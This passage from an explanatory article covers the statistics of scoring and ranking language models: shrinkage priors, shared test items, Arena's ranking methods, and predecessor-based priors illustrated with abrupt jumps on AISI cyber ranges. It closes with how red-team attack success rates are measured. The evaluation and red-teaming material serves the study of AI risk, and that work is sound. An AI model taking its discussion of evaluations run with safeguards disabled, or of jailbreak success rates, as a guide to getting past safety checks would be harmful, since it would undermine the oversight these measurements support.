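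n = 2.80² × 0.42/0.02² ≈ 8,200

items for each model. A common prior can't reduce this number, because with equal n it shrinks the gap and its standard error by the same factor.

Giving both models the same items reduces the noise in the difference between their scores. Both models tend to fail hard items and pass easy ones, and this shared effect of difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If the two models' results on an item have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 0.42(1 − ρ)/n. With a correlation of 0.6, about 3,300 shared items are enough. On 500 items, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points instead of 2.9.

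The assumed correlation of 0.6 may be a little high. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a difference on shared items is usually about the same as that of one model's score. This implies a correlation of 0.5, at which an evaluator would need about 4,100 shared items. Many benchmarks are far smaller. Leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, has fewer than 100. With 100 tasks, an evaluator can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

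### Shrinking scores from shared items

The usual formula assumes independent sampling errors, so it shrinks the gaps between models too much when they answer the same items. If every pair of models has a correlation of ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ of the sampling variance affects the gaps, and the best weight for a gap is

n/(n + (1 − ρ)k)

With a correlation of 0.6, the right prior strength for shrinking gaps falls from 83 to 33. On 50 items, the evaluator should then keep 60 percent of each gap, whereas the usual formula keeps 38 percent.

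This can change the result for the eight models from the earlier example, which all got 0.700 after shrinkage with 50 results each. If they had all answered the same 50 items and their results had a correlation of 0.6, the evaluator should have subtracted only 0.0017 from the variance of their raw scores, instead of 0.0042. The estimated V would then be 0.0007, the raw scores would get a weight of about 0.31, and the top model would score 0.725, though the evidence that the models differ would still be weak.

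Testing models on the same items gives a more precise estimate of the differences between their scores, but not of their average score. With 50 shared items and a correlation of 0.6 between models' results, the group's average has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many models take the test. This error matters if the evaluator compares the models with a fixed standard or with models that answered other items.

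An evaluator can also use shared items to correct the score of a model tested on only a few items. Suppose the model with 18 successes in 20 was tested on 20 of the same 500 items as the model with 430 successes. If the second model got 19 of those 20 right, it scored 0.95 on them and 0.86 overall, so they were probably easier than the rest. If the two models' results on the same items have a correlation of 0.6, the first model's score should come down by about 0.6 × 0.09, from 0.900 to 0.846, which is below the second model's 0.86 even before the evaluator applies a prior. Product ratings rarely allow this correction, because the buyers of two products are mostly different people.

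### Noise from runs and noise from items

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Wang calls the resulting variation prediction noise, and the variation from having one set of questions rather than another data noise. If a model answers each of n items r times, the variance of its score is

item variance/n + run variance/(nr)

More runs reduce only the second term. Item noise falls only when the evaluator adds items.

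Wang found that run noise is usually the larger part when two models answer the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half of that from runs. Suppose it is exactly half, and that the difference between two models with scores near 0.70 has the total variance that Wang's rule predicts:

| Test | Answers per model | Standard error of the difference |
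|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 run | 500 | 2.0 points |
| 500 items, 10 runs | 5,000 | 1.1 points |
| 500 items, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 items, 1 run | 5,000 | 0.6 points |

Repeating the test ten times nearly halves the standard error, but the same number of answers to new items would reduce it much more. With fewer than about 820 items, no number of runs would give 80 percent power to detect a 2-point gap.

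Repeated runs are still useful when new items are hard to get. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with a score of 0.5 needs an 11-point lead to be significantly better if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Pairing the results or averaging many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The balance between run noise and item noise depends on settings such as temperature, which makes answers more random as it rises. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so the balance may differ for preference votes or safety tests.

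Evaluators often understate the noise in their scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60 percent too small. The real sampling variance would then be about three to six times the reported one. An evaluator who subtracts the reported variance will overestimate V and shrink too little, which is the opposite of the mistake with shared items.

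A model's own runs can also provide its prior. In their comparison of 72 ranking methods, Hariri and colleagues used one greedy run per question as a prior for a model's ordinary runs. In a greedy run, the model always picks the most probable next word. With a single ordinary run per question, this prior reduced the variance by 16 to 52 percent. But when they pooled all four sets of problems, agreement with the ranking from 80 runs fell from 0.865 to 0.786. Some models do relatively better or worse in greedy runs, and the prior carries that bias into the ranking.

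### Where models have unequal numbers of results

Models usually have equal numbers of results on standard benchmarks, but the numbers normally differ in preference arenas, where people vote between two models' answers and older models have had longer to collect votes. They also differ when agent tasks are so expensive that an evaluator runs fewer of them on some models, or when early access to an unreleased model ends before testing is complete.

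A model sometimes has no results on part of a test suite. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra joined the website's web-development ranking on 5 September 2026, its text ranking on 11 September and its search ranking on 13 October. Anyone who averaged the rankings in late September would have had to leave out the model's search score. Missing results reduce n, and the remaining tests may also suit the model unusually well or badly. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings vary substantially between subjects on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A fairer comparison would use only the tests for which all the models have results.

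### How Arena treats a new model

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two AI models' scores predicts how often users will prefer one to the other.

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every publicly available model typically has the same chance of selection, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20 percent are between public models only. Arena lists a new public model once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more.

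Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores "preliminary" for models that collected votes anonymously before their release. The mark stays until a model has received enough new votes after release, but the policy doesn't specify a number. The mark therefore indicates when votes were cast, and a model with few votes doesn't get one if they all came after its release.

On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, a model's score after 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points if its opponents are about equally good. The 95 percent interval therefore extends more than 20 points either way. In the week to 6 September 2026, the whole top ten on Arena was within 15 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 from 72,099.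 In late November, IT之家 reported that the models in 7th to 10th place were within 2 points of each other.

The specialised rankings are less certain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that in October 2026 the top-ranked model in mathematics could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

How much a prior matters on Arena depends on which models the evaluator groups together. If the true scores in a group have a standard deviation of 30 points, the prior counts as much as about 130 votes, and a new model's raw score has a weight of 88 percent at the 1,000-vote minimum. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the prior counts as much as about 1,200 votes, and the raw score's weight at that minimum is 45 percent.

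### Is there feedback on Arena?

Unlike buyers in a marketplace, voters in Arena's battles can't avoid a model with a low score, because the site chooses both models. When selection is nearly uniform, low early scores don't reduce the number of votes a model gets later. The marketplace study's main reason for a stronger prior therefore hardly applies.

An older rule made early bad luck matter a little more. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, then a weight of 1, or 3 if it was in the top ten. A good model that bad luck had kept out of the top ten would therefore collect votes at a third of the rate of a top-ten model. But it would already have 3,000 votes and a standard error of about 6 points, and further votes would slowly correct the mistake. As late as 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026)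 mentioned extra sampling for new and leading models, but the current policy no longer does.

Unequal sampling can also distort scores because a Bradley–Terry model never fits human preferences exactly, so the scores depend partly on which pairs are compared most often. Sargent and colleagues note that different sampling policies can produce different rankings from the same preferences, even with unlimited votes. They correct for this by weighting each vote by 1/π, where π is the probability that the platform would choose that pair. Arena also reweights its votes and says that its scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. Reweighting doesn't remove the extra noise in the score of a model with few votes.

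Arena's retirement of models is the closest parallel to the marketplace's feedback loop. Arena may stop testing a model if several developers offer cheaper models with higher scores, which could make an undeserved low score permanent. Retirement would usually come after the model had collected many votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers of proprietary models tend to have higher Arena scores, and that these scores appear to correlate with how many models they release and how many battles those models play. Feedback could contribute to this, but richer developers probably also build better models and release more of them. We can't tell these two explanations apart from the correlation alone.

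Users' choices have recently gained some influence. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10 percent of its direct chats, where the user picks the model, into battles between two random models. It found that a model has an advantage in these battles if the same company made the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. This would have favored companies whose models users pick often, so Arena added a term to its calculation that estimates the advantage and removes it.

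### Testing more where the order is unclear

Uniform sampling treats models equally, but it uses many votes on pairs whose order is already clear. Several methods published in 2026 instead focus votes on closely matched pairs.

*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) presents a method for finding the best few models in a group. With 15 models, there are 3,003 possible sets of five, and the method keeps an account for each set, starting at 1. On every new question, it bets that models outside the set will do better than models inside it, using past results to choose which models to bet on. If the set really is the top five, these bets lose or break even on average, and the account has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The method rejects sets whose accounts reach 20 and stops when only one set is left. The evaluator can check the results after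 every question without raising the risk of error, because the 5 percent limit covers the whole process.

Each bet compares scores on the same question, so the difficulty common to all models cancels out. To save effort, the method puts most questions only to models whose place is still in doubt, but it sometimes puts one to every model. It does this with probability 1/√t on question t, which is 10 percent on the hundredth question. A good model with an unlucky start can therefore recover, which some products in the marketplace simulations never could. In tests on six benchmarks, the method needed 35.5 to 38.4 percent fewer answers to find the top five than an earlier method that stops testing a model once its place is settled. It needed 45.6 to 68.4 percent fewer to decide whether one particular model belongs in the top five.

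*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) ranks models from preference votes, using a sorting algorithm to choose the pairs and a language model to choose prompts likely to produce a clear preference. The paper tests this method by replaying existing Arena votes on 46 models. With 9.7 percent of the votes, the ranking agreed with 61.0 percent of users' preferences, compared with 62.6 percent for a ranking from all the votes and 50 percent for a random order. On two other data sets, the method used 6.8 and 21.8 percent of the votes, and agreement was at most half a percentage point lower than with all of them. Choosing the prompts helped only modestly, requiring fewer votes than random prompts in 57 to 59 percent of trials. Most of the reduction in votes probably comes from comparing fewer pairs and stopping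 early.

Sargent and colleagues add cheap predictions from a language model judge and use human votes to correct the judge's bias. Their method gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. In simulations, it cut costs by up to 53 percent without losing precision. They also prove that a platform must keep choosing some pairs at random to get reliable estimates, unless the judge is perfect.

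These methods make the number of results depend on early scores. If the prior is right, the shrunken score is still the expected true score, whatever rule the evaluator used to stop testing. The simple estimate of k is less robust, because it assumes that the amount of testing is unrelated to quality. An evaluator could instead estimate k from a first round in which all the models answer the same number of items, or fit a hierarchical model to all the results.

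### Who bears the cost of an error

A developer whose model ranks too low loses standing, and perhaps customers, much as an unlucky seller loses sales. A wrong ranking also harms users if it leads them to choose a worse model. If a service answers a million questions a day, a model that is 2 percentage points less accurate gives 20,000 more wrong answers daily. Sargent and colleagues add that rankings influence which models developers invest in and how governments respond to AI.

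An unsafe model can also harm people who never chose to use it. A prior that pulls an alarming early result toward the average protects the developer from bad luck, but other people bear the risk if the result was accurate. When an early result is alarming, an evaluator who can run more tests should do so before relying on the prior.

If more testing is impossible, the evaluator should account for the unequal harm from the two kinds of error in the decision rule and keep the prior as a best estimate. Suppose wrongly approving an unsafe model is 19 times as bad as wrongly delaying a safe one. The evaluator should approve a model only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent. Changing k to get the same decision would also change the scores of every other model.

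### Errors that shrinkage can't repair

A prior reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct an error that pushes every result in the same direction. Suppose a model has a true score of 0.70 on new questions, but was trained on 20 percent of the test items and their answers and gets all of those right. Its raw score will average 0.76. With m = 0.70 and k = 83, its shrunken score will average 0.723 after 50 items, 0.751 after 500 and 0.759 after 5,000. More items from the same contaminated source make the evaluator more confident in the wrong value. The formula also treats this model exactly like one that hadn't seen any test items and had a true score of 0.76.

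Contamination can even weaken the shrinkage. If some models have seen more of the test than others, their scores will differ by more than their abilities do, and the subtraction method will treat the extra variation as differences in ability. For example, if true scores have a spread of 5 points and contamination adds an independent spread of 5 points, the estimated k falls from 83 to 41. With unlimited items, the formula would give the raw score full weight, although only half of the variance between models would reflect ability.

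Automated judges cause a similar problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the sources of variation in benchmarks scored by a language model and shows that part of the error remains however many items the evaluator adds. A judge that favours one model's style will favour it on new items too. Adding different judges or checking their scores against human scores can help.

A flawed scoring rule can hurt the best models most. Arena used to score agents on how quickly they recovered from failed commands, so an agent whose commands never failed got no credit. Shrinkage would have made this worse, because the most reliable agents had the fewest failures to score, and their scores would have moved furthest toward the average. In October 2026, Arena replaced the rule with one based on failures per command.

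An evaluator can detect contamination by writing new items of the same kind and giving them to all the models. If one model's score falls by 6 points and the others' fall by 1, the new items are probably slightly harder, and the remaining 5 points are a rough estimate of what that model gained from having seen the old items.

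## What should a new version's score be shrunk toward?

Most of the examples so far shrink every model's score toward a group average. Often, though, the model is a new version of one that evaluators have already tested, so they could use the previous version's score as the prior mean. They could also use the new version's score from a cheap run, or a prediction based on its release date or its results on other benchmarks.

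### Four prior means

The formula k = m(1 − m)/V − 1 applies to all of these if V is the average squared gap between the prior mean and the true score. k should be large if the prior mean is usually within a few points of the true score, and small if it is often off by 10 points.

Suppose a new version gets 40 of 50 items right, a raw score of 0.80. With invented but plausible values for each prior mean, its shrunken score is:

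| Prior mean | m | Typical gap from true score | k | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 0.60 | 10 points | 23 | 0.737 |
| Previous version's score | 0.70 | 5.4 points | 71 | 0.741 |
| Prediction from other benchmarks | 0.78 | 4 points | 106 | 0.786 |
| Cheap run of the same model | 0.72 | 4 points | 125 | 0.743 |

The average of all models is a sensible choice if the new version is like a random draw from the group. That is doubtful when the group includes models from two years ago, because newer models are usually better and the average will be too low for them. Leaving out the old models helps, but may leave too few for a good estimate of k.

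The previous version's score is a good target if developers change their models moderately. A prediction from other benchmarks works only if results on those benchmarks still correlate with results on this one, and they may not if the developer trained the new version heavily for one kind of task.

Predicting a new version's score from its release date works only if the trend continues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time of this task length at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. Over six months, the length would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially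 exceeded both trends.

The February estimate had looked solid because leaving out any single model still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check tests whether the estimate depends on one model, but it can't predict whether the next model will follow the trend. AISI also fitted its curve to the most capable models at each date, so a prior based on it would be too high for a small, cheap model released on the same day.

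Using a low-compute run of the same model as the prior avoids guessing about the future, but it works only if lower compute affects all models about equally. AISI's tests suggest it may not. In its main set of hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task to keep results comparable. In its longer tests, it allows up to 100 million and finds that recent models benefit most from a larger limit. If the true score is the success rate with a large limit, a prior based on runs with a small limit would lower the newest models' scores the most.

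An evaluator can check all four prior means against past versions. For each prior mean, the evaluator can estimate V from the gaps between its predictions and the scores those versions later got, using the same subtraction as for a group of models.

An evaluator can also combine several predictions. Suppose the previous version's score, raised by the usual improvement, gives 0.74 with a typical gap of 5.4 points, and other benchmarks give 0.78 with a typical gap of 4 points. If their errors are independent, the best combination is 0.766, with a k of about 172. But an unexpected advance in training would make both predictions too low, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, k is only about 118.

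### What a predecessor's results are worth

If a previous version got 350 of 500 items right, an evaluator might be tempted to set m = 0.70 and k = 500. That would treat the old results as if the new version had produced them. The old score differs from the new version's true score for two reasons: luck in the old test, and real change between the versions. If these are independent, their variances add up:

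V = m(1 − m)/n₀ + τ²

Here n₀ is the number of old results and τ is the standard deviation of the score changes between versions. With m = 0.70 and n₀ = 500, the sampling variance is 0.00042. If τ is 5 percentage points, τ² is 0.0025, so V is 0.00292 and k is about 71. The 500 old results therefore carry as much weight as about 71 new ones.

| Standard deviation of changes | Worth of 50 old results | Worth of 500 old results | Worth of unlimited old results |
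|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 45 | 255 | 524 |
| 5 points | 30 | 71 | 83 |
| 10 points | 14 | 19 | 20 |

When versions differ a lot, more testing of the old one soon adds little. If scores change by 10 points between versions, going from 50 old results to 500 adds only as much information as five new results. An evaluator who can run 450 more items is better off running them on the new version.

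To estimate τ², the evaluator takes the variance of the score changes from past updates and subtracts the part due to luck in the old and new scores. Suppose past changes had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, all measured on the same 500 items. If the two versions' results on each item have a correlation of 0.5, luck contributes a variance of 0.00042 to each change, which leaves a τ of 5 points. Four or five past updates from one developer give only a very rough estimate of τ, so it may make sense to pool updates from several developers.

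The formula for V also assumes that luck in the old score is independent of luck in the new one. If the new version answers 50 of the 500 items the old version answered, the evaluator can get a better estimate by using the correction for shared items described earlier.

### When new versions are usually better

Developers release a new version because they think it is better, and it usually is, so the average change between versions is above zero. Suppose versions improve by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points around that average, but the evaluator sets m to the old score of 0.70. With n = 50 and k = 71, the prior has a weight of 71/121, so the new version's shrunk score is on average 2.3 points too low. With 500 new results, it is still 0.5 points too low.

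Even so, the prior that ignores the improvement is better than none. At n = 50, the typical error is about 6.2 points for the raw score, 4.7 for this prior and 4.1 for one with m = 0.74. However, the raw score's errors are random, while the prior that ignores the improvement is consistently biased against new versions.

This bias can change a ranking when some models have more results than others. With m = 0.70 and k = 71, the new version's score of 40 out of 50 shrinks to 0.741, so the new version ranks below a heavily tested rival known to be at 0.75. With m = 0.74, k is about 65 and the score shrinks only to 0.766, so the new version ranks above the rival.

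Some evaluators may measure past changes from zero instead of from the average change. The root mean square change is then 6.4 points, and k falls to about 45. This weaker prior only reduces the bias to 1.9 points. The proper remedy is to move the prior mean up by the average improvement.

The expected improvement should also depend on the old score, because a version at 0.97 can't gain 4 points. Measuring the improvement in log-odds handles this well. A gain from 0.70 to 0.74 is 0.20 in log-odds, and the same step takes a model from 0.50 to 0.55 but from 0.95 only to 0.959.

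### Old trials as a prior in a simulation

Hariri and colleagues simulated using old results to help rank new versions. They made eight artificial models with average accuracies from about 0.30 to 0.75, giving each model its own success probability on each of 30 questions. They created 50,000 sets of updated models by randomly changing the Beta distributions from which the success probabilities came. In about 86 percent of these sets, the updated models had a different true order from the originals, although the agreement between the two orders averaged 0.88 out of 1.

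The prior consisted of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 trials of each original model, added to the new trials. A trial is one answer to each of the 30 questions. With few new trials, this prior gave a more accurate ranking than a uniform prior. As new trials accumulated, the strongest priors, including the one from 16 old trials, came to give a less accurate ranking than the uniform prior.

The predecessor calculation explains why. A single trial in this simulation has a sampling variance of about 0.0071, and the average squared change in a model's accuracy is about 0.0034, equivalent to 5.8 points. So 16 old trials are worth

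0.0071/(0.0034 + 0.0071/16) ≈ 1.9

new ones, and even unlimited old trials would be worth only about 2.1. Hariri and colleagues counted each old trial as a full new one. When the updated model has four trials of its own, the 16 old ones therefore get 80 percent of the weight, though they deserve about a third. In terms of squared error, adding one or two old trials helps on average however many new ones there are, while adding 16 does harm once there are three new ones.

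Hariri and colleagues leave practical guidelines on the number of old trials to future work. The calculation suggests that the old results should count as no more trials than the sampling variance of a single trial divided by the variance of the changes between versions. The simulation may overstate the benefit of shrinking toward the old score because none of its updates is a dramatic leap. It may also understate the benefit because it draws new success probabilities for every question, whereas in practice the questions that were hard for the old version are often hard for the new one.

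They also suggest using a base model as a prior for a fine-tuned one, or a full model as a prior for its quantized version, which stores its numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources. Quantizing usually changes a model less than a new round of training does, so a stronger prior is easier to justify for a quantized model.

### A greedy run as the prior

In their later test on 20 real reasoning models, Hariri and colleagues used a cheap run of the same model, the greedy run described earlier. They drew one ordinary run per question, ranked the models with and without the greedy prior, and compared both rankings with the one from all 80 ordinary runs. With the prior, this agreement varied less from one draw to the next. Its average rose on three sets of problems and fell on the hardest, HMMT'25:

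| Set of problems | Agreement between greedy and ordinary rankings | Effect of prior on agreement with 80-run ranking | Fall in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT'25 | 0.635 | −0.022 | 16% |
| AIME'25 | 0.660 | +0.008 | 17% |
| AIME'24 | 0.739 | +0.020 | 42% |
| BrUMO'25 | 0.768 | +0.049 | 52% |

The prior helped most where greedy runs ranked the models in much the same order as ordinary runs did. This pattern comes from only four problem sets, but it held up for different groups of models. In 1,000 random subsets of 5, 10 or 15 models, the greedy prior still gave the best average agreement on the three easier sets, but not on HMMT'25.

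Greater stability is weak evidence in the prior's favour, because a fixed set of coin flips would stabilise the scores just as much. With one ordinary run per question, the greedy run counts as much as the ordinary one and is the same in every draw. Half of each score is therefore fixed, which halves the standard deviation of the scores.

The prior can make a ranking worse, as it does for two models on HMMT'25. In ordinary runs, gpt-oss at medium reasoning effort averaged 0.455 and LIMO-v2 averaged 0.347. In the greedy run, LIMO-v2 was ahead by 0.433 to 0.400. Adding the greedy run as a prior halves the noise in the gap between the two models, but it also cuts the average gap from 10.8 points to under 4. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single ordinary run puts the better model ahead about 93 percent of the time without the prior and 85 percent with it.

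The prior lowered agreement most in the pooled test mentioned earlier, by 0.079. Pooling the four sets gives each model 120 questions instead of 30, which roughly halves the random error in an ordinary run's average. But if a model tends to do worse in greedy runs, more questions don't remove that tendency. On three of the four sets, gpt-oss at medium effort did worse in its greedy run than in its average ordinary run. Pooling therefore made the ordinary run much more reliable but probably improved the greedy run much less, and the greedy run still got half the weight.

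Hariri and colleagues recommend checking on a small pilot sample that the two kinds of run rank the models similarly, and using a uniform prior if they don't. An evaluator who uses the greedy run as a prior should give it less weight when there are many questions.

### An abrupt change

Relying on a previous version is riskiest when the new one can suddenly do something its predecessor couldn't. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into). According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11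 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 12 of its runs. With a uniform prior, its posterior would be Beta(1, 13), which has a mean of 0.07. If an evaluator used that posterior as the prior for GPT-6 Astra, counting the old failures in full, and the new model succeeded in all 11 of its runs, its shrunken score would be 12/25, or 0.48. A reader would conclude that GPT-6 Astra breaks into the network about half the time.

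This prior gave 11 successes in a row a probability of about one in 2.5 million. Such a result is a good reason to reject the prior, but the formula (km + s)/(k + n) gives the prior the same weight whether or not the new results fit it.

Expert judgment would not have been a safe substitute. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. But a prior based on the previous version would have worked well for the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have led to a high predicted score, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

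The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was less extreme on other hacking tests. The security firm Irregular tested both models on real software and hardware and in simulated attacks. The success rates in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* are:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
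| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. The score changes for this one pair of models therefore ranged from zero to 49 points, and reached nearly 100 points on Zero Energy. An evaluator can't take a value of τ from one test and use it on another.

If changes like the four in the table were typical, a previous version's record would hardly matter. Their root mean square is 32 points, which makes k about 1 for a model with an old score of 0.27, so all its old results together would count about as much as one new result. Someone who expected an average improvement of 30 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points, could justify a k of about 10.

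GPT-5.6 Sol may not be the right predecessor either. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so part of the jump may come from comparing a cheaper model with a more expensive one. AISI also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Changes in test conditions, like changes in the model, add to the difference between an old score and a new one. A τ estimated from updates within one line, under fixed conditions, would be too small for this comparison.

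An all-or-nothing score also makes progress look more abrupt than it is. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier range with 32 steps, and that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If only complete attacks counted, Opus 4.6 would score zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step. The average number of steps completed would have been a more informative basis for a prior.

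Even results for the same model can go out of date. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in training), and it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement over the earlier checkpoint could be luck. If the two were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of those about 18 percent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who pools results from several checkpoints under one name assumes that τ is zero.

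### Priors that weaken when the data disagree

Using a small k for every new version reduces the risk from abrupt change, but it gives up most of the benefit of the old results in the usual case, where the new version is similar to its predecessor. Statisticians have developed several kinds of prior that are strong when old and new results agree and weak when they don't.

A mixture prior combines two beliefs. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the new version is an ordinary update, with m = 0.70 and k = 71, and a 10 percent chance that the old score is useless, in which case any true score is equally plausible. After the test, Bayes' rule revises these two probabilities according to how well each belief predicted the result. The final score is the average of the two shrunken scores, weighted by the revised probabilities. With 50 new results:

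| Raw score | Shrunken with k = 71 | Shrunken with mixture prior | Probability of an ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 98% |
| 0.80 | 0.741 | 0.743 | 96% |
| 0.90 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 64% |
| 0.96 | 0.807 | 0.934 | 6% |

The mixture changes almost nothing for a score of 0.72 or 0.80. At 0.96, it nearly ignores the old version.

On Zero Energy, a mixture prior that gave 90 percent of its weight to the prior from GPT-5.6 Sol's supposed 12 failures and 10 percent to a uniform prior would have adjusted quickly to GPT-6 Astra's successes. Astra's score would have been 0.37 after one success, 0.63 after two and 0.77 after three. After all 11 successes it would have been 0.92, compared with 0.48 under the fixed prior.

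The 10 percent figure is a judgment, and the evaluator should base it on how often past updates brought abrupt changes. The figure matters most for moderately surprising results. For a raw score of 0.90, lowering the figure to 2 percent would reduce the shrunken score from 0.820 to about 0.79. For the 11 successes on Zero Energy, the same change would make no visible difference.

A heavy-tailed prior, mentioned earlier as protection for exceptional models, has a similar effect without a separate assumption about useless old scores. Here it describes changes in score between versions, for example with a Student's t distribution instead of a bell curve. Suppose a new version scores 0.40 on 50 items, 30 points below its predecessor. The ordinary prior with k = 71 raises its score by about 18 points, while a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation raises it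 by about 9. With the same score on 500 items, the ordinary prior still adds almost 4 points and the heavy-tailed one adds less than 1.

Power priors come from clinical trials, where researchers often want to add patients from an earlier trial to a small new one without treating the two groups as the same. A power prior counts each earlier patient as a fraction a of a new one by raising the likelihood of the old data to the power a, which gives the method its name. For a success rate with a Beta prior, s₀ old successes in n₀ results add a·s₀ to α and a·(n₀ − s₀) to β, so the old data contribute a·n₀ to k. For the predecessor whose 500 results are worth 71 new ones, a is about 0.14.

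A power prior with a fixed fraction, a, is just another way to choose k, and it doesn't weaken when the old and new results disagree. Some power priors therefore use the value of a that makes the new results most probable. For example, with a uniform starting prior and an old score of 350 out of 500, a new score of 36 out of 50 gives an a of 1, so all 500 old results count in full. If the new score is 45 out of 50, a falls to about 0.005, so the old results count as only two or three.

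That is too sensitive for an evaluator with only one pair of versions. A new score may be close to the old one partly by luck, so it doesn't prove that the two versions are identical. The method gives the version with 36 out of 50 a score of 0.701 and treats it as known from more than 500 results, while k = 71 gives 0.708 with a more realistic uncertainty. A mixture prior is usually better here because it uses what the evaluator knows about past updates rather than relying only on one comparison.

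With any of these methods, a developer could try several predecessors, fractions and mixture weights and report the combination that makes its model look best. Hariri and colleagues list such cherry-picking as a possible misuse of their method, and ask users to document any prior of their own. The evaluator can also publish the prior before testing the new version, and report the raw score and the number of results beside the shrunken score.

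## How should sparse red-team results be adjusted?

Red-teamers test whether they can make a model do something it should refuse to do. They usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, which for a well-defended model may be based on few or no successes. The shrinkage formula still works if s counts the attackers' successes, but lower scores are now better. However, red-team results fit the formula's assumptions less well than exam results do, and underestimating a risk can do more harm than overestimating it.

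### What the rate counts

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that most published attack success rates give the share of goals that attackers reached, not the share of attempts that succeeded. A goal is usually one harmful request, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each. In one published comparison, a method that collected 392 responses to every request had a success rate of 0.89, and a rival that collected only one had 0.31. A request with a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so those two rates don't show which method is better.

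Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. Both rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and must do so accurately, which they call measurement validity. Poorly chosen requests can make the estimates less accurate. The researchers checked ten requests about political activities from a published set of supposedly harmful requests and found that only one clearly broke the policy in question.

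The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also be wrong. In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.50, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. But it makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other, so the measured rates average 0.60 and 0.46. Shrinking both rates toward the same value would narrow this false gap without removing it.

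### Attempts that resemble one another

The formula treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. But red-teamers learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. They also try many variations of one idea, which tend to succeed or fail together. They may work harder on one model than on another, so a model can have a higher attack success rate only because its testers were more persistent.

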